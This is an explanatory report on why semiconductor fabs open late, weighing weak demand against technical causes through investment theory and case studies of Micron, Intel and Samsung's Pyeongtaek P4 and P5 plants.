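# Weak Demand and Missing Customers as Causes of Chip Factory Delays

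## How a chip factory is built and what counts as a delay

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. An advanced one costs more than $20 billion, and many in recent years have opened long after the date their owners first announced. If some were late because there was not yet enough demand for their chips, the time they took is poor evidence of how fast a company can build a fab when the demand exists.

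### From decision to full output

Expected demand sets the size of a chip factory, or fab, from the start. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* describes how Micron, an American maker of memory chips, plans its construction. The company estimates how fast the memory market will grow, how many wafers that growth will require, and how much cleanroom area it must build to produce them. A cleanroom is the dust-free hall where machines process the wafers.

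The owner then needs a site and permits. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief from the research centre CSET, cites 12 to 18 months for air-quality permits on some large American projects and an average of 4.5 years for a full federal environmental review. An owner can save one to two years by extending or refitting an existing plant, according to *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs*, a study of advanced fabs by the consulting firm BCG. So far the owner has spent money on land, design and lawyers, and can still drop the project cheaply. Many projects are still uncertain at this stage. In *Fabs Valued at Nearly $50 Billion to Start Construction in 2020* (2019), SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, counted 18 fabs due to break ground the next year and gave eight of them, worth more than $14 billion, a low probability of going ahead.

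After groundbreaking, crews pour the foundations and put up the shell, which is the building without a fitted-out cleanroom or production equipment. SEMI expected most of the fabs that started construction in 2020 to begin installing equipment in 2021, so building the structure and enough cleanroom to begin installation takes roughly a year when things go to plan. NIST, the agency that runs the federal chip subsidies, published a similar schedule in July 2024 for ID1, Micron's first new fab in Boise, Idaho. The *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* gave a construction start in 2024, a finished concrete shell in spring 2025, tools in place by spring 2026 and a first wafer that summer.

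Builders install the air, water, gas and power systems inside the shell. The most advanced cleanrooms allow no more than ten particles in a cubic metre of air (Quartz, 2026), and filters often cover the entire ceiling. Estimates of what these systems cost differ widely, presumably because they include different items. Quartz, drawing on the newsletter Construction Physics, puts air, exhaust and ultrapure-water systems at close to two-thirds of the cost of the facility. SEMI puts mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems at roughly 25 per cent of construction cost.

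Tools are the production machines: the lithography scanners that print circuit patterns, and the equipment that etches, coats and polishes the wafer between printings. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* counts 1,200 of them in a typical fab. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, gave a figure of 2,000 for a large modern one, with an average of 50 connections per tool, according to Semiconductor Digest. One leading-edge scanner costs more than $150 million, and BCG expected the next model to cost about twice that. Owners have to order such machines well before the cleanroom is ready, and builders plan around their arrival. Wachsnicht's *Closing The Loop* (2022) describes a contractor's method of planning backwards from tool installation. Installation takes time, so production starts after the building is finished. Micron's first New York fab was to have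 its building complete in 2028 and start production around 2030, according to Construction Owners' *Micron Keeps NY Fab on Track, Accelerates Idaho Expansion* (2025).

Most of the money goes on equipment. *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), a study by BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, puts equipment at about half of a new fab's capital cost and construction at 20 to 40 per cent. Blaschitz's later figures, $4–6 billion for the facility out of a total of more than $20 billion, imply an equipment share of 70 per cent or more. The 2020 study also covered cheaper kinds of fab, so the higher share is probably more accurate for leading-edge fabs today.

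Once a fab's tools are installed, engineers run trial wafers and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. Customers then test samples, a step called qualification, before they order in volume. Micron told investors in June 2025 that customer qualification would follow the first wafers from Boise, TrendForce reported. The last stage is the ramp, in which the fab raises its output and its share of working chips to the planned level. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp.

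For an owner with doubts, what matters is how much money has gone by each point. Here is a rough reckoning for a $20 billion fab, from Exyte's facility cost and the two estimates for building services:

| Where the owner stops | Spent so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Before groundbreaking | Land, design, permits | Small |
| Bare shell | $1.3–4.5 billion | 7–23% |
| Cleanroom and utilities finished, no tools | $4–6 billion | 20–30% |
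| Tools installed | Nearly $20 billion | Nearly all |

The shell figures subtract the cost of services from the facility's cost. Services make up two-thirds of that cost by the Quartz estimate and a quarter by SEMI's. This method is crude, since some services are installed with the structure, but the jump in the last row remains after any reasonable correction. The owner's real commitment comes somewhat before installation, when it signs the tool orders, and even then it may be able to postpone some deliveries. It can also equip the fab one portion at a time. BCG lists building beyond near-term need as an ordinary design choice, so a half-empty cleanroom does not by itself show that anything went wrong.

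### Slip and lead time

Lead time is the time from the start of construction to volume production. A slip is the gap between an announced date and the later date that replaces it. News stories mostly report slips, while the statistics mostly measure lead times, so the two are easy to confuse.

VerWey found that about 635 fabs built on new sites from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. In the United States, it rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. VerWey mainly suspects regulation caused the slowdown, although the count leaves out any permitting before construction. The count also includes days when no work was done, so if a fab stood empty for two years because memory prices had collapsed, those two years would be part of the average.

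Measured construction time also depends a good deal on the start and end points. Blaschitz gives 38 months for an American fab and VerWey gives 918 days, or about 30 months, but Blaschitz counts from permitting and design. SEMI's fab database, which VerWey used, separately records the arrival of equipment, the first silicon and the start of production. A count that ends at first silicon will be shorter than one that ends at volume production.

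The length of a delay also depends on the baseline. Under the 2024 plan, ID1 was due to produce its first wafer in summer 2026. By June 2025 Micron was promising wafers in the second half of 2027, and a year later the target was mid-2027, according to Construction Owners' *Micron's Boise Megaproject Accelerates as First Chip Fab Nears Equipment Installation* (2026). That target is about a year later than the 2024 plan but slightly earlier than the 2025 statement.

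Micron's New York project fell behind schedule before construction began. Construction of the first fab was to run from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2028. The schedule that a county agency approved in November 2025 ran from the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030, The Central New York Business Journal reported. The finish moved back 27 months, six from the later start and 21 from lengthening the planned build from 30 months to 51. The draft plan of June 2025 had the campus's third and fourth fabs opening in 2035 and 2041 and the whole site reaching full output in 2045, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. That long timeline isn't considered a delay because Micron announced it that way.

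A hypothetical project shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a company announces a fab that will break ground in January 2021 and reach volume production two years later. The market then weakens, and the company decides to wait three years. It can wait before breaking ground or after finishing the shell.

| | Announced plan | Owner stops at the shell | Owner postpones groundbreaking |
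|---|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking | January 2021 | January 2021 | January 2024 |
| Shell finished | January 2022 | January 2022 | January 2025 |
| Idle after groundbreaking | None | Three years | None |
| Volume production | January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Slip | None | Three years | Three years |
| Lead time | Two years | Five years | Two years |
| Active building time | Two years | Two years | Two years |

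In both cases the fab opens three years late and the crews need two years to build it, but a database of lead times would list the first choice as a five-year fab and the second as a two-year fab. The owner could also keep a smaller crew working without a break for five years because finishing sooner would bring no benefit. This is called pacing, and it makes the dates even harder to interpret because there is no idle period to subtract.

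### Demand-driven and technical delay

A delay is demand-driven if the owner chose to delay because it did not expect to sell the factory's output profitably at the original date. A technical delay is one that money and willing buyers would not have removed at the time, because it was caused by problems with construction, labour, tools or the manufacturing process. A delay is also technical if builders are waiting for a permit, since having more customers would not have made the agency issue it sooner.

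Both definitions depend on what would have happened if buyers had been waiting, which makes some cases hard to classify. A site may be short of electricians because the owner saw no reason to pay the higher wages that would have attracted them. The shortage is real, but the delay is still at least partly demand-driven. Conversely, a fab may lack customers because its process does not yet work well enough for anyone to trust it, so the missing demand has a technical cause.

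Micron said it pushed back the dates for its New York project based on how long the industry has taken to build fabs on new sites in the United States, Construction Dive reported. That appears to be a technical reason, but if some of those fabs were slow because their owners chose to wait, Micron's new schedule includes time for that waiting as well as for construction.

The distinction between delays caused by weak demand and delays with technical causes matters most for a takeoff, a period when AI speeds up its own development and then economic growth, so that demand for chips far exceeds supply. Owners would then have little reason to wait for buyers, but the technical causes of delay would remain.

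### The chip cycle and three kinds of chipmaker

Demand for chips can reverse within a few quarters, but new capacity takes years to build. When chips run short, prices rise and many companies start fabs at about the same time. Those fabs then open together, sometimes after demand has already weakened. Prices can then fall a long way because most of a fab's cost is sunk by the time it opens. Varas and colleagues put the investment at about $20 billion and running costs at up to $2 billion a year, so an owner may lose less by selling cheaply than by leaving the tools idle. Companies cut investment, demand catches up with capacity, and the next shortage begins. *Semiconductor Industry Overview* (2023), from the Saudi university KAUST, attributed slower growth in global chip sales in the second half of 2022 to this cycle.

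Weak demand affects memory makers through low prices. Their chips follow common standards, so customers can easily switch suppliers, as the Department of Commerce notes in explaining why Micron has to watch its costs so closely. A memory maker can therefore nearly always sell what it makes, but the price may not cover the cost. The department treats periods of operating at a loss as a normal part of the business. Memory makers all face much the same price, so they have reason to hold back new fabs at the same time.

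A foundry makes chips that other companies design, so for a foundry, weak demand takes the form of a missing customer. Varas and colleagues count it as a strength of foundries that they can spread investment risk over many buyers worldwide, but this applies only to a foundry that has many buyers. Designs do not move easily between suppliers, because each is made for a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre. Nenni remarks that a design for TSMC's 5-nanometre node is easier to move to TSMC's own 3-nanometre node than to Samsung's 4-nanometre one. A foundry can therefore have an empty shell even when the industry as a whole is short of chips, because it lacks an anchor customer, a buyer whose committed orders are large enough to justify equipping the fab.

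Companies such as Intel design processors and make them in their own fabs. The industry's term for them, "integrated device manufacturer", also covers memory makers, but memory sells so differently that it is better treated separately. Intel's fabs start with one customer, the company's own product business. If Intel's processors lose sales to a rival's, its fabs can run short of work while the rival's supplier is at full capacity. Such a company can offer its spare capacity to outsiders, but then it also has to win customers for its fabs, as a foundry does.

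## Why a chipmaker may choose to wait

A chipmaker that builds a factory before it is sure of its buyers will have chips to sell if they come, but if they don't, it will have spent billions of dollars on machines that are of little use except for making chips. Often it can wait a year to see whether the buyers appear before deciding. Economists have worked out when waiting is the better choice, and their theory largely explains why an owner might finish a building and then leave it empty. The theory also gives reasons to build before the buyers arrive, some of which get stronger the longer construction takes.

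### Spending that cannot be undone

Business schools teach that a company should invest when the present value of a project's expected income at least equals its cost. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that this rule is wrong when the company cannot get its money back but can choose when to spend it. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) set out the theory at book length.

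Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a company that can instantly build a widget factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. The expected income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, which leaves an expected profit of $300, so the textbook rule is to build.

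Suppose the company instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. It then pays $800 for income worth $1,650, a profit of $850. The chance of that profit is one in two, and it would come a year from now, so it is worth $386 today. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, even though the company gives up the first year's sale.

Waiting lets the company avoid a loss if the price falls, since a factory built today for $800 would then be worth only $550. If the factory cost less than $642, the possible loss would be too small to justify missing a year's sales, and the company should build at once.

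A chipmaker that tries to sell its scanners or other fab tools in a slump will probably get little for them, because the likely bidders are other chipmakers facing the same weak demand. Pindyck illustrates this problem with a steel plant, which its owner can sell to another steel company, but not for much if demand for steel has fallen.

There is some evidence that companies behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity, and found that it explained both the timing and the size of the investments well. Copper mines, like memory-chip makers, sell a standard product at a volatile price. The evidence from whole economies is weaker. The theory implies that stock-market volatility should affect total investment, but Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*,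 did not find a statistically significant effect.

### Stopping between stages

Pindyck's model assumes that a factory is built instantly, but a fab takes years to build, and its owner can change its mind along the way. Majd and Pindyck examine how this affects the decision to invest. In their example, a factory costs $6 million and the company can spend at most $1 million a year on it, so construction takes at least six years. The factory earns nothing until it is complete, so each instalment buys only the right to pay the next one. Every quarter, the company decides whether to continue based on what a finished factory would be worth, which fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year.

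The solution is a cutoff for each stage. The company spends the next instalment only if a finished factory would currently be worth at least this much:

| Still to spend | Finished factory must be worth at least |
|---|---|
| $6 million | $11.02 million |
| $5 million | $9.49 million |
| $4 million | $7.03 million |
| $3 million | $5.21 million |
| $2 million | $3.32 million |
| $1 million | $1.82 million |

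The first figure, $11.02 million, is about twice the present value of the spending, which is $5.65 million. Part of that gap reflects the six years of earnings lost while the factory is being built, rather than uncertainty. Without that effect, the cutoff is $7.69 million, 36 per cent more than the spending. This is the better measure of how much caution the theory implies. The cutoff rises quickly with risk. If the standard deviation is 40 per cent, the uncorrected figure increases to $24.53 million.

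The cutoff falls as construction proceeds, roughly in proportion to the money still to be spent, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. An owner with a finished cleanroom and no tools has spent 20 to 30 per cent of the total, as estimated in the previous section. That is between the second and third rows of the table, where the cutoff is still most of what it was at the start. A finished building is therefore weak evidence that the owner will equip it, because a moderate fall in expected profits can still stop the project at that stage.

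Majd and Pindyck assume that stopping and restarting cost nothing, so in their model the best plan is always to work at full speed or not at all. Real owners have to maintain an unfinished site and may lose their crews to other projects if they stop. Those costs could make working slowly cheaper than stopping and restarting, which is presumably one reason owners pace projects. They also make some stopping points better than others, because a weathertight building with no tools in it is much easier to leave alone than a half-installed production line.

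*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods, cites a 2000 study by Koeva in which a sample of American companies took about two years on average to install a facility, with no significant dependence on the business cycle. If owners often paused half-built plants in bad times, average construction times should lengthen in recessions, so the finding is a reason to doubt that pausing is common in industry generally. It doesn't rule out waiting before groundbreaking, which leaves construction time unchanged, and chip plants may be unusual because so much of their cost comes at the end.

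### Shell first, tools later

At least two large chipmakers have made a policy of building a factory's shell and then waiting to add capacity inside it. Intel (2022) told investors that it was "aggressively building out" shells, which it described as the smaller part of a fab's cost but the part with the longest lead time. Under this approach, which it called Smart Capital, it would add capacity when its products were ready, the market was good enough, or customers had committed. Intel also hoped to share the risk, and reported that some potential foundry customers were willing to pay in advance to secure capacity.

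In October 2022 Samsung announced a similar policy for its foundry business, called "Shell-First". It would build the shell and cleanroom regardless of market conditions, then install equipment in line with demand. Samsung planned to build a second production line this way at Taylor, Texas. It had scheduled the first line there to start production in the second half of 2024, but warned that the date could change with the market.

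An empty cleanroom lets a chipmaker serve a new customer sooner. If the building takes two years and the tools take one, a company with an empty cleanroom needs one year to serve that customer, instead of the three it would need if it had built nothing. Putting up the building in advance costs perhaps a quarter of the price of a complete fab.

The policy also works in a rising market. Hornbeck (2026), in *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production*, reports that Samsung moved the start of full-scale cleanroom construction at a fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, from early 2027 to early in the third quarter of 2026. The fab is intended for high-bandwidth memory. Samsung could secure the space several months sooner without yet deciding how many tools to put in it.

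Shells cost little compared with tools, but a company can still build too many. Intel's next chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors that the capacity investments of recent years had been "well ahead of demand" and "unwise and excessive", Calcalist reported. His finance chief, David Zinsner, described the new approach as being ready to build when customer demand materialises, according to Manufacturing Dive. This resembles the 2022 policy, which also made new capacity depend on customers, but Intel was now willing to spend less before those customers appeared.

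Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes* (2026) reports that Intel's spending on tools was rising while its spending on construction eased, and that the forecast for its total investment in 2026 had risen to more than $20 billion. A company that builds first and equips later would shift its spending from construction to tools in this way.

### A worked rule for ordering tools

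A simple calculation with illustrative figures gives a rough idea of how sure a chipmaker has to be of its customers before it orders the tools for a factory.

Suppose a cleanroom is ready and the owner is considering buying $10 billion of tools, which take a time L to install. If the tools are in place but there are no customers, the owner loses c a year in capital costs and obsolescence, assumed to be 25 per cent of the tools' price, or $2.5 billion. If there are customers, the fab earns a profit of m a year, assumed to be $4 billion after running costs and the same $2.5 billion charge. The chance that customers are ready within L is p.

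Compare an order placed today with an order placed a month later. The first gives the owner a working fab one month sooner, and after that month there is no difference between them. So only the one month counts:

- If customers are ready by then, ordering today gains a month's profit, at the rate m.
- If they aren't, ordering today costs a month of idleness, at the rate c.

Customers might also arrive during the month, but this matters less the shorter the delay. Ordering today is better if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means that p must be greater than c/(c + m). With c = 2.5 and m = 4, that is 2.5/6.5, or about 38 per cent. An owner should therefore wait if they think the chance of having customers in time is one in three, but order if they think it is even.

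The same comparison works for the building if p is the chance that the owner will need it for a customer as soon as it is finished. Buildings lose value slowly, so this example uses an annual charge of 10 per cent.

| Decision | Cost of a year's idleness (c) | Profit lost in a year's delay (m) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a $2 billion shell | $0.2 billion | $4 billion | 5% |
| Build and fit out a $5 billion cleanroom facility | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | 11% |
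| Order $10 billion of tools | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | 38% |
| Order the tools when profits are half as high | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | 56% |

In its simplest form, the case for building the shell early is that a one-in-ten chance of landing a large customer is enough to justify the shell but not nearly enough to justify the tools.

The 38 per cent figure depends on the assumption that delayed sales are lost for good. If half the customers would wait for the fab instead of going elsewhere, a delay would cost only about $2 billion a year and the owner would need a chance of 56 per cent. The figure also depends on m being profit after the capital charge. If the $4 billion were profit before the charge, the owner would need a chance of about 63 per cent. Advance payments from customers would lower the required chance, to 24 per cent if a customer agreed to cover half the cost of any idle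 time.

The 38 per cent figure is best read as a minimum, because the calculation assumes that an owner who waits a month will then order whatever happens. During that month, the owner might learn that its best prospect has signed with a competitor, and never order at all. This is the option to wait from Pindyck's example, and it makes waiting more valuable than the calculation shows. If important news is due soon, the owner should want better odds than 38 per cent before ordering now.

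Weak demand lowers p for some chipmakers and m for others. A foundry without an anchor customer has a low p. A memory maker can nearly always sell its chips, so its p is close to one, but in a slump its m can fall to zero or below. If m is negative, waiting is better even if buyers are certain, because each sale loses money once the cost of the tools is counted. As long as m is positive, c/(c + m) is less than one, so an owner certain of profitable demand never waits under this rule. A takeoff would bring demand close to certain.

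Under this rule, slower installation can lead an owner to order tools sooner, because starting only when a customer appears would be too late. Suppose there is a steady 30 per cent chance each year that a large customer will appear. If tools take one year to install, the chance of having a customer by the time they are ready is 30 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the owner waits. If they take 18 months, the chance is 41 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the owner orders now.

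### Long construction times as a reason to build early

*Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (Aid, Federico and colleagues, 2014) examines this effect in the electricity industry, where a small wind farm may take one year to build and a nuclear plant eight to ten. In the paper's model, demand for electricity changes randomly around a trend, and a planner decides when to add generating capacity and how much. The planner pays for new capacity when ordering it, receives it after a fixed delay, and cannot remove it later. Having too much or too little capacity is costly, and the cost rises with the square of the gap between capacity and demand. Competing investors would arrive at the same plan, provided each took the price as given.

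The solution is about committed capacity, which means everything already running plus everything under construction. The planner orders more whenever committed capacity drops below this level:

*expected demand at the end of the delay − a deduction for paying early − a deduction for caution*

The first deduction accounts for the planner paying now for capacity that is useful only later. The second accounts for the risk that demand falls short of expectations and leaves the planner with surplus capacity.

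In the simplest version, demand grows by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus random shocks. A longer delay then increases the demand growth expected during construction, while the deduction for caution stays the same. Aid and colleagues give an example in which demand starts at 10,000 megawatts and grows by 300 a year on average, with random variation of about 600 megawatts over a year. If construction takes eight years, the planner expects demand to grow by 2,400 megawatts in that time. The two deductions total 527 megawatts, so committed capacity should be 1,873 megawatts above today's demand. If construction takes one year and the uncertainty is the same, the formula puts committed capacity about 230 megawatts below today's demand, so the planner lets demand exceed that capacity before building more.

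Aid and colleagues conclude that when construction takes a long time, the trend of demand matters much more than its volatility, and misjudging the trend does much more harm than misjudging the volatility. The reverse is true when construction is quick. The contrast is less sharp if demand grows by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, because the deduction for caution then also grows with the delay. In their simulation of percentage growth, at 3 per cent a year, a 10 per cent increase in volatility lowers the planner's response to demand by about 2 per cent. A 10 per cent increase in the delay raises the response by about 2.4 per cent if the delay is eight years, but by only 0.3 per cent if it is one year. A fab takes two or three years to build, so volatility would still be the larger influence when growth is slow. The trend would count for more in a fast-growing market, because the effect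 of the delay is proportional to the growth rate.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) explains why construction time weakens the case for waiting. If a company could add capacity instantly, it could wait for demand to appear and then meet it, so its only possible mistake would be building too much. More uncertainty makes that mistake more likely, so the company waits longer. When construction takes time, the company can also have too little capacity until the new plant is finished. Uncertainty increases both risks, but the risk of building too much favors waiting, while the risk of a shortage favors building sooner.

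Bar-Ilan and colleagues quantify this effect for an electric utility. When a plant takes one year to build, moving from very low to high uncertainty makes the company start its next plant about a year later. When it takes eight years, the same change makes the company start very slightly earlier. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reaches a similar result with a different model. Uncertainty discourages investment when construction times are short, but encourages it up to a point when they are long enough. The safest reading is that long construction times make uncertainty matter less. They make it a reason to build sooner only in some cases, and then only slightly.

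The argument is weaker for some chipmakers than for utilities. A utility has to meet demand, and Bar-Ilan and colleagues assume that a unit of shortage costs it two and a half times as much as a unit of idle capacity. On that assumption, and with no discounting of future costs, uncertainty no longer affects the decision once construction takes more than about ten months. If a shortage costs only a tenth as much as idle capacity, that threshold rises to more than seven years. A chipmaker with large margins and loyal customers is more like the first case, while a foundry that has yet to sign a customer may be closer to the second, since it has few sales to miss. In both models, demand also rises and falls smoothly, whereas a foundry may be waiting for a single company to say yes or no.

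### Rivals and slumps

Pindyck's main exception to the value of waiting is that a company may have to invest quickly to keep a competitor out, especially where the market has room for only one of them. Economists call this pre-emption. The company that builds first gets the sales and makes the next plant less profitable, so its rival may decide not to build. Bar-Ilan and colleagues point out that a long construction time has much the same effect as the threat of a rival, because both force the company to commit before it knows what demand will be.

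When Samsung announced a new plant in October 2014, shares in SK Hynix, its competitor in memory chips, fell by more than 8 per cent at one point that day, according to Fortune's *Samsung to spend $14.7 billion on new chip plant* (2014). The fall suggests that shareholders expected the extra supply to hurt SK Hynix's profits, even though the plant was not due for completion until the second half of 2017. It does not show whether SK Hynix built less as a result, which pre-emption would require.

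Designs are hard to move between foundries, so a foundry that misses a contract may lose several years of orders. That makes m larger than a single year's sales and lowers the chance of demand that justifies ordering tools. Capacity may also help to win the contract. The Asia Business Daily reported that Choi Si-young, the head of Samsung's foundry business, said the company needed capacity customers could trust regardless of market conditions. If he is right, p is partly under the owner's control. A foundry that waits for customers before building may keep waiting, because customers want to see the factory first. An empty cleanroom is a compromise, but it may not persuade a customer who doubts the process that will run in it.

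A slump can be a good time to build for a related reason. The owner needs customers when the fab opens, and the longer construction takes, the less today's market helps predict demand at that point. Aid and colleagues also study demand that tends to return to a normal level after a disturbance. If it returns quickly compared with the construction time, the planner almost ignores current demand and builds for the normal level. For example, if half of any shortfall in demand disappeared each year, a fab that took two years to build would open with only a quarter of the shortfall remaining. An owner that stopped work at the bottom of the slump would be reacting to conditions that would mostly have passed by the time the fab opened.

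A chipmaker that keeps building when demand is weak gains even more if its competitors have stopped, as memory makers tend to do together. When demand recovers, it will have new capacity while the others are still waiting for theirs. In the second half of 2022, just as growth in global chip sales was slowing, Samsung announced its policy of building cleanrooms regardless of market conditions.

Building through a slump has two weaknesses. A company has to fund the fab when its profits are lowest, so the strategy suits those with large reserves. It also depends on other companies not doing the same. If every memory maker did, their fabs would open together and the price recovery each had counted on might not last.

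## Memory plants stopped by downturns

During the slump of 2022 and 2023, memory makers cut spending within months of one another and mostly did not keep building. Work stopped on at least two large plants in South Korea, one of them for nearly two years.

### How a fall in prices stops construction

The two main kinds of memory chip are DRAM, the working memory of a computer, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. The cost of running a fab hardly changes when the price of either falls. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of chips a year, spends $5 billion making them and puts the other $5 billion into new capacity. If prices halve, it has nothing left to invest. A new fab also looks less profitable, so the company has less reason to expand.

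The actual fall was larger. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip for personal computers fell 62 per cent, from $3.41 in spring 2022 to $1.30 in September 2023. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in the next.

In September 2022 Micron said it would invest about $8 billion in the coming financial year, down from $12 billion. Three months later it lowered the figure to between $7 billion and $7.5 billion. It planned to cut spending on tools by more than half but spend more on construction, to meet demand it expected in the second half of the decade. In October 2022 SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half.

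Samsung waited longer, announcing a cut in memory output only in April 2023, and said at the time that it would keep investing in cleanrooms. It spent 48.4 trillion won on chip plants in 2023, slightly more than the year before, but the annual total does not show what was happening at individual sites.

Companies cut tool orders first, because that saves the most money and reduces supply soonest. They cut cleanrooms next, since cleanrooms are no use without tools. Stopping work on a new building shell saves little and does not raise current prices, because the shell is meant to meet demand several years away.

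When prices recover, a company with empty cleanrooms will equip those before it builds another building shell. New shells are therefore among the last projects to restart, and construction can stay paused long after the market improves. Something like this happened at Pyeongtaek, Samsung's main chip-making site, south of Seoul.

### Samsung fills P4 and stops P5

P3, Samsung's third fab at Pyeongtaek, shows roughly how fast the company builds there without a long halt. Samsung broke ground in 2020, received the first tools in May 2022 and began mass production that summer, according to Chiang in *Samsung: P3 plant construction on schedule*.

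The next plant was P4. Samsung C&T's *P4-PJT FAB Building Construction Work Contract* (2022), a notice from the group's construction company, valued the main building at 2.6 trillion won and gave the construction period as October 2021 to October 2024. Samsung was still placing large orders for P4 in December 2022, after memory prices had been falling for months. Daum's *Samsung Engineering and Samsung Heavy bag big P4 contracts* reported one order worth 794 billion won for a substation and other facilities.

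The fab has room for four production lines, or phases. The trade site SemiMedia reported that Samsung meant to build a memory line first, then a foundry line, then another of each. Chiang and Chen reported in *Samsung reportedly to prioritize memory production facility at Pyeongtaek Plant 4* that the construction company told its partners in February 2024 that the second memory cleanroom would come before the first foundry cleanroom. Samsung attributed the change to the state of the chip market. Sixteen months earlier, it had announced that its foundry business would build cleanrooms regardless of market conditions.

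Work on P5 had begun in 2023, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung to resume P5 fab project in Pyeongtaek as memory cycle stabilises* (2026), which also describes a groundbreaking planned for 2024. Crews were probably preparing the site in 2023, with the main structure to follow. Two Samsung companies disclosed P5 contracts worth 391.5 billion won in 2023, less than 1% of the more than 60 trillion won that the industry now expects the fab to cost.

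At the start of February 2024, reports appeared that work at the site had stopped. Fan wrote in *Samsung reportedly halts Pyeongtaek Plant 5 construction* that Samsung had halted some of the work, citing sources who played down any change to the overall investment plan. Samsung said it had paused for an inspection. Some analysts thought the real reasons were the weak market and the losses of Samsung's chip division, which came to 2.18 trillion won in the last quarter of 2023, as Chiang and Chen reported.

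The analysts' explanation is much more convincing, because an inspection would not normally last for most of two years. Samsung's own comments also partly support it. In September 2024, a Samsung representative declined to give an update on the company's production lines but said it might adjust plant construction as demand changed, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Suspends Construction and Contract Plans for Pyeongtaek P4* (2024).

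The timing is harder to explain because memory prices had already stopped falling when Samsung halted P5, and the market improved through 2024. By midyear, Samsung was installing NAND tools in P4, which TrendForce called "previously unused", and had approved a DRAM line there. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung to invest more capital as chip recovery confidence grows* reported an operating profit of 10 trillion won for the second quarter. So Samsung had money again more than a year before it resumed work on P5.

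Part of the answer is that P4 still had empty space. Tools went into its first phase in 2024, and in July 2025 two Samsung builders won contracts for finishing work, one worth 1.46 trillion won and the other, for the fourth phase, worth 910 billion won. Both run to the end of July 2027, 33 months after the end date in the original building contract. That gap overstates P4's delay, since its first line was in use well before July 2027. P3's construction contract similarly ran to the end of 2024, more than two years after its first line had started production.

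Samsung also had trouble with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor. HBM accounted for much of the growth in 2024, but Samsung lost to SK Hynix in one generation of it, HBM3E, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Differentiation from Existing Plants with the Introduction of the "Triple Fab"*. Buyers wanted HBM but preferred SK Hynix's chips, so some of Samsung's weak demand had a technical cause.

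The same article mentions a controversy over design changes at P5, which will have cleanrooms on three floors, compared with two in the earlier Pyeongtaek fabs. Samsung may have used some of the halt to redesign the building. The halt still looks mostly due to weak demand, though a weak memory market is too simple an explanation for the period after mid-2024.

### When work on P5 restarted

Press reports give at least four different timelines for Samsung's P5 plant. In June 2024, Tsai and Yeh, in *Samsung to resume P5 construction as AI surges memory demand*, expected work to resume as early as the third quarter of that year and finish by April 2027. Three months later, Samsung was reported to be postponing even the remaining phases of P4.

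The next reports came in July 2025, when *Samsung to restart P5 fab construction after two years* (Chen and Chen) said that Samsung was about to resume work. By September, workers were putting up steel frames and taking safety training, according to *Samsung restarts Pyeongtaek P5 fab to secure HBM4 capacity* (SemiMedia, 2025). Yet in November, *Samsung revives P5 fab construction for memory supercycle* (Chen and Kuo) said that P5 "will begin construction". In January 2026, SemiMedia again reported that Samsung was preparing to restart, with structural work one or two months away. *Samsung to restart construction of Pyeongtaek P5 chip plant* (Wang and Tsai) expected that work to resume the following month, while *Samsung speeds Pyeongtaek P5 fab toward 2028 output* (Tsai) reported that month that Samsung was already accelerating it.

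Samsung itself was more definite, announcing on 16 November 2025 that a management committee had recently decided to go ahead with the frame of P5 and that the line would begin commercial operation in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung to invest 450 tril. won over next 5 years* (2025). The Asia Business Daily gave the same account. One of its reporters visited the site on 4 February 2026 and found a large concrete frame, dozens of cranes and an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 workers a day. The reporter wrote that the cranes had started working again in November. In March a contractor disclosed an order to install floor decking in the fab building, according to VentureSquare's *Deoksin PC signs contract to construct deck plates*.

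November 2025 is therefore the best date for the restart, though some crews may have been back by September. If the halt began around the start of February 2024, it lasted about 21 months. Dating the restart to the September report would make it 19 months, and dating it to March 2026, when contracts for the fab's floors were appearing, would make it 25.

The reports disagree partly because "restart" can mean a decision, workers clearing the ground or steel going up. Some also describe plans, which can change, so the June 2024 story may have been accurate about what Samsung intended at the time. The sources also differ on when the halt began. The "two-year hiatus" of July 2025 implies a start in mid-2023, while Wang and Tsai put it in 2025.

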